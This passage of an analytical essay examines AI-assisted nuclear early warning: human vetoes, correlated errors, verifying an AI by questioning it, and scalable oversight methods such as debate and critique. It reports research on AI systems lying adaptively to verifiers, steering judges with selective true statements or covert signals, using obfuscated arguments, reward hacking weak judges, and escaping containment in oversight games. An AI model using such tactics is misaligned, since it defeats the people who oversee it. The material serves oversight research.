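| Officer with rates 0.90 and 0.10, concurs in 80% of false alarms | 1,998 | 99 | 10% | 9 to 20 |
| Machine that randomly reverses the system's report | 917 | 91 | 9% | None |

The officer in the second row makes twice as many errors as the one in the third, but is the more useful check over a wider range of harms from a wrong decision. An officer's usefulness depends mostly on whether their information is independent of the system's. Accuracy still matters to some extent, since a coin toss is also independent of the system but provides no information about whether an attack is under way.

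Simulations in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) show the same pattern. Combining human and AI estimates helped most when their errors tended to run in opposite directions, and the gain shrank as the errors became more alike. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites evidence that people's decisions correlate more with other people's than with machines'. If that is true of warning crews, an officer's second opinion may improve another officer's assessment less than it would improve the AI system's.

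People may not notice that the AI used the same evidence they did, and so treat its advice as independent confirmation. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. In the third row, a commander who made this mistake would put the chance of attack at 47 percent when it was really 10. In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, showing people useful AI advice can make their decisions worse. If the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI eventually does better alone than as an adviser. That supports deferring to the AI, but only where the person's own contribution is too small to make up for the double counting.

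American warning procedures once had a similar weakness. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013, appendix) quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, on how NORAD weighed its evidence. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and agreement between any two could justify a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor would be enough to reach that level of confidence.

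Suppose the satellites and radars each have an independent false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In calm times, a false warning requires both to be wrong, which happens once in 10,000 alerts. In the crisis, an error by either is enough, so the rate rises to about 2 percent, roughly 200 times as high. Blair also reported that NORAD was prepared to count an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack.

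China may have less independent evidence. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China's early-warning posture probably lacks dual phenomenology, which is confirmation by two different kinds of sensor, and that China is looking to technology to limit false alarms. If an AI system and an officer both relied on the same kind of sensor, they would probably share many errors, however good the AI was.

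### Combining evidence instead of verdicts

The agreement rule misses more attacks partly because it reduces everything the officer has seen to a yes or a no. The evidence may be weak or strong, so the officer needs a cutoff for reporting an attack. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 contingent criterion model, in which that cutoff depends on what the machine has reported. After an alarm from a good machine, the operator should accept weaker evidence.

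Suppose, in the example, that a missed attack and a false launch are equally bad. Before hearing from the system, the officer should report an attack only if the evidence is at least 999 times as likely under a real attack as under a harmless alert. After the system reports an attack, a factor of about ten is enough. If a missed attack is instead ten times as bad as a false launch, the officer should confirm a reported attack if the evidence favors it even slightly.

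Lowering the officer's cutoff for confirming an alert can prevent most of the misses caused by the veto. Suppose the strength of the officer's evidence follows one bell curve for harmless alerts and another of equal width for attacks. If the officer lowers the cutoff enough to confirm 98 percent of attacks, the officer's false-alarm rate rises from 10 to about 31 percent. If the officer's errors are independent of the system's, the two together then miss 3 percent of attacks instead of 11, and their false-alarm rate is 0.3 percent, still less than a third of the system's alone.

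The pair could do better still by sharing the strength of their evidence. The best method, if their errors are independent, is to average the two and give more weight to the more sensitive detector. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centers of a detector's two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. It is about 4.65 for the system and 2.56 for the officer, and the combined figure is:

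√(4.65² + 2.56²) ≈ 5.31

With a neutral cutoff, the officer and the system together would miss about 0.4 percent of attacks and raise false alarms on about 0.4 percent of harmless alerts. The system alone has a rate of 1 percent for each error. A less accurate officer could therefore reduce both errors if the government knew how much weight each detector deserved and the officer judged the strength of the evidence well. Always following the better detector would ignore the officer's evidence. Experiments suggest that people adjust to machine advice less than the theory recommends.

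Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed an automated alarm and a human monitor whose errors were partly correlated. They showed that the alarm setting that performs best alone, which designers usually choose, is not the best for the pair. The best setting also depends on how the person monitors the alarm and how much other work they have. A developer who tuned a warning system to perform best alone could therefore leave the government with a worse combination of system and officer.

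### A veto used only in doubt

The agreement rule requires the officer to find positive evidence of an attack. A government might prefer a looser rule, under which the system's assessment stands unless the officer finds a reason to doubt it. When the officer cannot tell whether there is an attack, the looser rule lets through a warning that the agreement rule would block.

Suppose the independent officer has grounds to doubt 40 percent of the system's false alarms and cannot tell about another 50 percent. For real attacks, the figures are 2 and 8 percent. These add up to the earlier veto rates of 90 and 10 percent. In the million alerts, vetoing only when the officer has grounds for doubt stops 3,996 false alarms but misses about 20 real attacks. The agreement rule, which also vetoes when the officer cannot tell, stops another 4,995 false alarms but misses about 79 more real attacks, a ratio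 of 63 to 1. The agreement rule is therefore better if a missed attack is less than 63 times as bad as a false launch, and vetoing only on doubt is better above that ratio.

This comparison probably overstates the value of the looser veto, because it assumes that the officer's doubts come from independent evidence. An officer who has just read a confident assessment may feel less doubt, even when the assessment is wrong. The officer may also hesitate out of dread at what the report says. If dread is as common in real attacks as in false alarms, a veto based on it distinguishes between them no better than chance.

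Campagner and colleagues state that overrides are useful only if the machine is wrong more often than right when a person overrides it. They examined seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In four of them, the AI was more accurate than the doctors and the overrides failed this requirement, so the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's alone. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times, and the AI was right in 238 of those cases.

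Their requirement treats vetoing a real warning and accepting a false one as equally bad. In the nuclear example, even the officer with shared errors meets it easily, because 1,998 of the 2,097 vetoed warnings are false. Almost any veto would meet it when real attacks are so rare, so a government would also have to compare the harm each kind of error would do.

### What survives without the numbers

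One objection is that nobody can estimate these numbers for a nuclear attack, and researchers who have tried have run into this problem. Barrett and colleagues needed the probability that leaders would launch after a serious false warning during a crisis. They knew of no past cases, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. According to the summary of *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, such figures "may be fuzzy" because there may be little evidence behind them.

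The objection does rule out using the threshold of 91 as a guide to policy. If one alert in a million came from a real attack, the threshold would be about 91,000. If the chance were one in ten, as it might seem in a grave crisis, the threshold would be about 0.8, and the veto would do more harm than good unless a missed attack were less harmful than a false launch. A government cannot use the model to decide whether to give an officer a veto unless it is willing to guess both the chance of attack and how harmful each error would be.

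Several conclusions hold regardless of those guesses. The condition for simple deference doesn't depend on the prior chance of attack or on how harmful each kind of error would be. A veto cannot add false alarms or reduce missed attacks compared with launching on the system's report alone. The veto becomes less valuable as an attack becomes more plausible. If the officer concurs in 80 percent of the system's false alarms instead of 10 percent, while confirming just as many real attacks, the threshold falls by a factor of 4.5, regardless of the prior chance of attack or the system's accuracy.

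A government could also partly measure how often officers make the same errors as the system. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) makes judging how signals depend on one another part of the analyst's job, and ordinary alerts would provide some data. In a year with as many alerts as NORAD's 1,544 routine conferences of 1979, a system with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would raise about 15 false alarms. If officers recorded their own judgment before seeing the system's, a year of records could distinguish independent errors from largely shared ones. Officers would concur in one or two of the 15 false alarms if their errors were independent of the system's, and in about 12 if they shared 80 percent of its errors.

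But those would mostly be everyday false alarms, and officers might do much worse with a convincing one like the one in November 1979. A government could test for this by planting realistic false attacks in exercises without telling the officers in advance. It would have to rely on simulations to estimate how often officers would veto a warning of a real attack.

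## How much an officer can verify by questioning the system

An officer who cannot reproduce an assessment may still be able to test parts of it by asking the system for evidence and checking the answers. The result would be evidence about the current warning rather than the system's past performance. Computer scientists have studied this kind of questioning since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a much weaker "verifier" that a claim is true.

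In a common illustration, a color-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The color-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they have changed places. If the colors differ, the friend always knows. If the colors are the same, the friend can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. A run of correct answers therefore convinces the color-blind person that the colors differ, even though they can't see the difference. This works only because the friend cannot predict the coin toss.

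An officer could play a similar game with a warning system by giving it unlabeled signals, chosen at random from tonight or from a quiet night, and asking which night they came from. Correct answers would show that the system detects a difference the officer cannot see. But they would not show that an attack caused the difference, since a military exercise could also make tonight's signals unusual.

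### Allowing for human mistakes

Textbook interactive proofs assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a person questions a language model about one fixed claim. The chance that the person carries out a check correctly is *c*, and the chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim is *q*. Since nobody knows these chances exactly, the paper uses a lower limit for *c* and an upper limit for *q*.

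The main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. Before asking anything, the organizer lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. The organizer then draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, the draw has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the violation, so *q*, the chance of missing it, is 0.99.

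A check is sure to expose a false claim only when the person executes it correctly and the correct result is a failure. The chance of this is at least *c*(1 − *q*), so the chance that a false claim survives the check is at most:

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

This upper limit is the false-pass bound. It allows for the worst case, in which every botched check passes.

The person keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by the upper bound on the probability that a false claim would pass that check. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out, though a rejected claim may still be true.

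### Why the guarantee holds whatever the system answers

If the limits on *q* and *c* are right, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the system lies and adapts each answer to the earlier questions. The proof resembles an argument about gambling and relies on the fact that the evidence value cannot grow on average when the claim is false. For example, if the false-pass bound is 0.525, the value grows by a factor of 1/0.525, or about 1.9, with a probability of at most 0.525, and otherwise falls to zero.

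A gambler who starts with $1, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavorable games has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. In the same way, the evidence for a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000.

A clever answer cannot improve those odds, because the person sets the bound before asking the question and the bound covers every possible answer. The checks need not be independent, but the bound must hold after any possible earlier conversation. Justifying *q* and *c* is the hard part.

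People want to follow up on a suspicious answer, but the system might have steered them toward a harmless question. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the person mix follow-ups with random checks, in proportions fixed beforehand, and count the evidence as if the follow-ups caught nothing. This can be very slow. Going through the 100-requirement schedule once would take 100 checks, but with *c* at 0.9 and δ at 0.05, the organizer needs 332 passed checks if every question is random and 1,663 if only one in five is.

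### How many checks fit into the time

Suppose the system claims that an attack is under way, and the officer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of believing a false claim. Each check takes 20 seconds, and the officer executes it correctly 95 percent of the time. If a correctly executed check passes a false claim half the time, the false-pass bound is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. The evidence value must reach 1,000. It is about 629 after ten passed checks and 1,197 after 11, so the officer needs 11. They take 220 seconds, more than half of a seven-minute threat assessment conference.

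The table repeats this calculation for other values of *q*. All the figures are illustrative.

| *q* | False-pass bound | Passed checks needed | Time | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 4 | 80 seconds | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 11 | 220 seconds | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 70 | Over 23 minutes | Under 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.9905 | 724 | About 4 hours | Practically zero |

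The last column is low because a true warning must also pass every check. The calculation assumes that 98 percent of the system's answers are adequate, meaning truthful and complete enough to pass a correct check. The chance that both the system and the officer perform properly is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 for one check and 0.931¹¹ ≈ 0.46 for 11. The actual chance of acceptance could be higher, since a true warning may pass even when the officer makes a mistake. But even if every answer were adequate, the officer's mistakes would lower the guaranteed minimum to 57 percent.

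In the earlier example of a million alerts, the system correctly reported 990 real attacks and raised 9,990 false alarms. Eleven checks would let through at most about ten false alarms, but they guarantee only that at least about 451 correct warnings get through. The independent officer's veto let through 999 false alarms and 891 correct warnings. Questioning could therefore make an accepted warning much more trustworthy, at the risk of rejecting more than half of the correct ones. If real attacks were a thousand times rarer, most accepted warnings could still be false, because δ limits only the chance of accepting a false claim, and the chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on how rare attacks are.

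Stronger checks help an officer more than additional ones, but only if a person can carry them out reliably. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two matrices, or grids of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication would expose any error if the person made no mistakes, but under the paper's assumptions about human effort, the person would still accept a false product up to 6.2 percent of the time. Five smaller random tests reduce that maximum to 3.3 percent, even though each test alone misses an error up to half the time. With the five tests, the person would accept a correct product at least 91 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the full multiplication.

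A government could also have a simple program select records and compare them with the originals. The program would rarely make mistakes and could finish 70 checks almost instantly. The officer would then depend on the program and the stored records, but engineers could examine a short program thoroughly in advance, which they could not do with the AI's reasoning.

### Sensor records and telephone calls

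Checks of randomly drawn sensor records can have a known *q* if the conclusion doesn't depend on every record being right. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls a computation robust if changing a small share of the answers it relies on would not change its output. Suppose an assessment would stay the same even if any tenth of its sensor readings were different. If the true readings do not support the assessment, more than a tenth of the readings the system cites must differ from the originals. Checking one reading at random then has more than a 10 percent chance of finding a discrepancy, so *q* is below 0.9. If the assessment would stay the same even with any half of the readings changed, *q* would be below 0.5, and 11 checks would be enough.

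Spot checks fail when the conclusion depends on every reading being right, because a single wrong reading that the checks missed could make it false. An officer who knew which reading was decisive could check it directly, but a system that combined thousands of faint signals might give the officer no way to identify it.

The officer also needs to know that the conclusion follows from the readings. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for robust computations that checks both the readings and the steps from them to the conclusion. The verifier saves a copy of the AI's state and restores it before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This is possible when the verifier controls the computer, as a military would with its own warning system. The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere the verifier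 does not reset.

In one experiment, researchers ran an image classifier on up to 67 million partial views of a handwritten digit, each showing six pixels, and took a majority vote of its answers. The program that checked the vote needed about 80 of those answers and about two milliseconds for the largest set of views. Its chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a trillion. But the researchers chose images with robust results, and they point out that a verifier could have estimated a majority this simple by sampling views without the AI's help. Likewise, if a warning were just a tally of sensors, officers could sample the sensors themselves.

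The method would be more useful for a system that processes the readings in complicated ways, though nobody has shown that such a system's warnings would be robust. Even then, the method would have the same limit as a formal proof, because a conclusion drawn correctly from the readings could still be a false alarm.

A second type of sensor can be a much stronger check. Suppose past alerts suggest that radar confirms only 1 percent of false satellite warnings. If the officer reads the radar correctly 95 percent of the time, the false-pass bound is about 0.06, so one radar check could replace four of the 11 record checks. But the 1 percent figure is an average from past alerts, and the guarantee needs a limit that holds for every kind of false warning. The officer also cannot count the same radar twice, because a second reading of the same piece of debris will probably give the same result.

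How much an officer can verify by telephoning a radar site depends on the exact claim. The operator can read out what is on the local screen, so *q* is close to zero for the claim that the warning display matches the radar. If the claim is that an attack is under way, *q* has to account for every way the claim could be false. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, so its operator could have confirmed the track in good faith. For that kind of false alarm, *q* is close to 1. Officers can therefore get much stronger guarantees that the system has reported the sensor data faithfully than that an attack is under way.

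### Many checks on one corrupted feed

Repeated checks add evidence only if each one could still expose a false claim that passed the earlier ones. Suppose one false alarm in five comes from a data feed in which every record is corrupt in a consistent way. The officer draws 11 records from that feed, finds that they all agree with the warning and calculates an evidence value of 1,197. A false alarm of this kind passes every correctly executed check, however many records the officer draws. The chance of accepting a false alarm could therefore be about one in five, which is 200 times the one in 1,000 the officer meant to tolerate.

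The number of screens that show an attack can be misleading for the same reason. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the simulated attack of November 1979 appeared at three command centers at once. The displays matched because they all showed the same simulation, so their agreement was not independent confirmation of an attack.

The random missile counts of June 1980 also came from a single source. The Department of Defense said NORAD's screen never showed them because it received its data by another route. If the fault had sent the other command centers matching, plausible numbers, it would have been harder to spot.

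Several of the repairs let officers compare sources. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it previously could not see. Under most conditions, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting bomber crews. The command centers also kept special voice circuits open to identify false displays quickly. An officer questioning an AI system would need similar access to original records that the system could not alter.

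### Why questions about intent have no known *q*

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not pass the alert to his superiors. He later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov was right, but nobody can say how often a false alarm would pass his test. One would pass if it showed hundreds of missiles, as the American alarm of 1979 did, rather than five. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the sunlight that set off Petrov's alarm had produced hundreds of reports. The test could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

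To put a limit on *q*, an officer needs some reason to think a false claim will fail a known share of the possible checks. The conference organizer has a complete list of requirements and fixed records to compare them with. There is no comparable list of what must be true if a foreign leader has decided to attack, and the decisive evidence may exist only in the leader's mind. If the officer asks why the leader would attack now, the system can offer another inference, which the officer cannot check either. The system could explain a false claim as fluently as a true one, so a fluent explanation doesn't verify the claim.

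Zhang and colleagues offer no guarantees for contested judgments or for claims whose evidence is unavailable, and they give no credit for questions that only clarify an answer. An officer could ask 50 questions about an adversary's motives and the evidence value would stay at 1. The answers might still be useful if they led the officer to something they could check, such as whether a particular submarine had left port.

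### What nobody has tested on people

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, which had no human participants, one language model defended an answer to an exam question while another, usually smaller, model questioned it. On 198 difficult science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15 percent of a stronger model's wrong initial answers and 67 percent of its correct ones, counting only answers that the stronger model never changed. On a harder exam, it accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the correct ones. In a separate test on the science questions, Zhang and colleagues told the stronger model to defend a wrong answer convincingly, and it succeeded 9 percent of the time.

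These results suggest that free questioning can stop working when the subject is too hard for the questioner, as it might be for an officer questioning a superhuman system. They do not test the mathematical guarantee, because the questioning model did not run prescribed checks or use an evidence threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the source of most of the simulations, also cautions that the formal conditions do not automatically hold when the verifier is a language model.

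For an officer, the 95 percent figure for correct execution may be the hardest to justify. The guarantee requires *c* to hold after every possible answer, including an accurate one laid out so confusingly that the officer misreads it. Zhang and colleagues note that an average success rate does not establish such a limit. A government could measure how often officers compare records correctly in exercises, but they might do worse at night when they believe missiles are on the way.

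The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim, so a revised claim needs a new review. If the system changes its assessment every few seconds as new detections arrive, the officer may never finish 11 checks on any one version. The officer could instead test a narrower claim that later data would not change, for example that the satellites recorded at least 50 launches before 3:10 a.m.

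## Using other AI systems to check the assessment

An officer might be able to check an assessment more thoroughly with help from a second AI system than by questioning the first one alone. This is part of a wider problem called scalable oversight, which is how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI that is better than they are at the task. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues asked how to train an AI toward goals when checking them often takes too many resources. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues applied it to systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

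Bowman and colleagues studied the problem before such systems exist by choosing tasks at which an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. One experiment had a time limit close to an officer's. Participants had five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it, but they could question a chatbot that had the full text. Without the chatbot, participants got 49 percent right. The chatbot alone got 59 percent, or 67 percent with the best prompting. People using the chatbot got 77 percent.

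The participants caught some of the chatbot's errors by asking it for a quotation and searching the story for it. They found the chatbot more useful for facts than for interpretation, where it was more likely to invent things. They were also overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 88 percent of the time. The sample was small, with four people per task in the final results. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the chatbot, but an officer could not learn this way from real attacks.

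Researchers designed most oversight methods for use during AI training, which can take months. Only the fast methods are useful during a warning. Suppose a system reports with 95 percent confidence that an adversary has fired 40 missiles at command centers, and the radars cannot confirm it for another ten minutes. The table shows how four methods would apply.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
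|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The assessment, and a second system's case against it | The officer's verdict | One system argues for the truth, and the officer can recognize the better case |
| Critique | The assessment and its evidence | Objections for the officer to check | The critic finds errors the officer would miss |
| Splitting the question | The assessment, broken into smaller questions | Answers that people judge and recombine | The parts include everything that matters |
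| Training on weaker supervisors' labels | Past alerts that officers have labeled | A new warning system, before any warning | The system learns what the officers meant, without their mistakes |

### How debate could find one wrong reading

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Each system's only goal is to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that claim holds, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth persuasively.

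In theory, debate can let a judge settle a question that involves far more evidence than the judge could read. Suppose a warning is based on 10,000 sensor readings. System A counts 6,000 that show a launch, and system B counts 4,000. Each must then give separate counts for the first and second halves of the list. Since their totals differ, their counts must differ for at least one half, which they then split again. After at most 14 rounds, they differ on a single reading. Computers could run these rounds almost instantly, and the officer would only have to compare that reading with the original record.

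A truthful opponent leads the officer straight to a decisive error that random spot checks could easily miss. But if both systems have the count wrong, the officer learns only that one of them is wrong. Guan and colleagues point out that people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any AI, which is also when it is hardest to justify assuming that one debater is truthful. A lying system can also use "obfuscated arguments", which are so complicated that even a capable, truthful opponent struggles to find the flaw.

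### Experiments in which the judge could not see the text

The early evidence came from reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the correct answer from two options 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after "consultancy", in which they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Dishonest consultants deceived them in 40 percent of cases.

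In a third of the debates where the judge reached the wrong verdict, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or right after changing their mind. Another round would have given the debaters a chance to respond. An officer with only a few minutes left may have to stop as early as those judges did.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with language models as debaters. The judges still could not read the story.

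| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, the AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single consultant. If the same holds for nuclear warnings, a system that explains its assessments very persuasively to an officer would be safer if a second system argued against it.

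The hidden story may account for much of this success. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but on tasks without a hidden article it gave the judge little or no advantage over answering alone. They also warned that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. A good warning system would be wrong much less often. When they let the consultant choose its own answer, judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not.

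When AI systems disagree about a warning, officers can check some of the disputed claims against a record. If the systems disagree about whether a satellite detected heat at a certain time, one of them can produce the reading. There may be no such record for the claim that a foreign leader intends an attack.

An officer can also see part of the evidence, unlike these judges, but has no time to study it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that came closer to this situation. Judges could read the story for a short time, and debate did not improve their accuracy. The debates were also very short, so the limited reading time may not explain the result.

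### Debates about facts that people get wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test on people, and it did not hide a text. Its five experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the people began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. In the main experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

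In the debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and it was still wrong about two times in five afterward. Judgments made with high confidence were more accurate. Of the people who were at least 85 percent confident after reading a debate, 75 percent were right, but this group was only about a quarter of the sample.

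Each debate in this study was at most 600 words long. At 240 words a minute, an officer could read one in two and a half minutes, about half the length of the shorter threat assessment conference that Odom timed. That is feasible, but the officer could otherwise spend that time calling radar sites.

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of small groups. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Groups that discussed the question after reading the debate gained nothing from doing so. A missile warning conference is a discussion, so this is some reason to record each officer's judgment before it begins.

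Replacing the officer with a weaker AI judge gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. A government would have to test its own judge, because success with one model is weak evidence that another will succeed.

### Steering an officer with true statements

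*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. A debater that has its own aim can usually win using any of many sets of true statements, so it can pick one that also serves that aim.

Suppose the officer asks whether missiles have been launched, and they have. One system correctly argues that they have, and mentions the adversary's recent threats and the bombers leaving their bases. It leaves out that the adversary's submarines are still in port and that its leader is traveling abroad. Everything it says is true, so the opposing system has no false statement to attack. The officer correctly concludes that missiles were launched, but is now too ready to believe that more will follow.

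In the model, a debater reports a series of probabilities, and the judge can detect only errors above a certain size. If the true figure is 70 percent and the judge can detect errors of five points or more, the debater can report 74 undetected. Each shift conveys little information, but the debater can choose the direction of each shift to send a message about a question nobody asked. The total information grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a longer debate gives the debater more room for steering.

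Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for a persistent bias. This makes the steering harder but gives the judge more work. Their model measures how much information the transcript contains, and they did not test whether that information changes what people believe. They also assume that the debater has an aim beyond winning. A warning system might have no such aim and still choose its evidence badly, for example because its training rewarded it for alarming or reassuring officers.

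### A critic instead of an opponent

Critique is simpler than debate. A second model reads the assessment and either agrees with it or objects, and the officer checks any objection. In the 40-missile example, the objection might be that all the detections came through one ground station. The officer could then call a station that receives the satellite data by another route.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic of the same strength assessed the solution, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing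 only from the solver. It made no measurable difference for the other two pairs.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. When the critic made no difference, judges treated its view as testimony and did much less checking of their own after receiving it. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. If officers reacted the same way, adding a critic could lead them to make fewer calls to radar sites.

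Where critics helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In a warning center, that would mean fewer false alarms with hardly any more missed attacks. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement, so an officer could get most of the benefit from reading one short objection.

A developer could also use a critic while training the warning system. AI models trained to please a judge often learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model earned higher and higher marks from the judge while its answers got worse. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable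 for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without, compared with 77.3 percent when a program checked its answers against the correct ones.

In early trials, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and soon won almost every case, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalizing critiques over a set limit, which was at most 150 words, but such a limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error. A critic rewarded only for defeating warnings might similarly learn to talk officers out of believing true ones.

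Developers could use several critics, but critics built on the same model may fail together. In Carro and colleagues' study, discussion improved the accuracy of seven-member panels drawn from different AI models, but not of panels of seven copies of one model.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine the scores of many weak overseers into a penalty on any action that they rate very differently from a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After each decision, a simple rule adjusts the weight λ on the penalty:

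new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the decision did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the tolerated rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.01 and η at 0.1, each harmful decision raises λ by 0.099 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.001, so 99 harmless decisions offset one harmful decision. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the rate of harm stayed close to α.

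The rule is a poor fit for nuclear warning because it becomes more cautious only after failures. Over years of harmless alerts handled correctly, it would become steadily less cautious, and the first failure that made it more cautious again might be a nuclear war. It also limits only the average rate of harm.

### As the gap in ability grows

All these methods become less reliable as the gap in ability between the system being checked and its checker grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly reliability falls, using games in which one AI model tries to catch, judge or contain another. They rated the models with Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. The table gives their estimates of how often the overseer succeeds when the other model is 400 points ahead in general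 ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate scores far higher than the other methods, but its 51.7 percent success rate is barely better than guessing. A judge who picks between two debaters at random succeeds half the time.

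The estimates allow for chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. A chain can bridge a larger gap in ability than a single check, but every check in it has to succeed. Three independent checks that each succeed 80 percent of the time will all succeed only 51 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues found that adding checks does not help if the model being checked has the advantage even over an overseer of equal ability.

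These were simple games, and the researchers instructed the stronger models to defeat the overseer. A warning system that makes honest mistakes would probably be easier to check. The study also includes the more hopeful idea that skill at some tasks has a ceiling. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if one is much more intelligent. Reading a number from a radar display is such a task, so a superhuman system would have little advantage over an officer in a dispute about the number. Judging a foreign leader's intentions probably has a much higher ceiling, if it has one.

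### Splitting the question into parts

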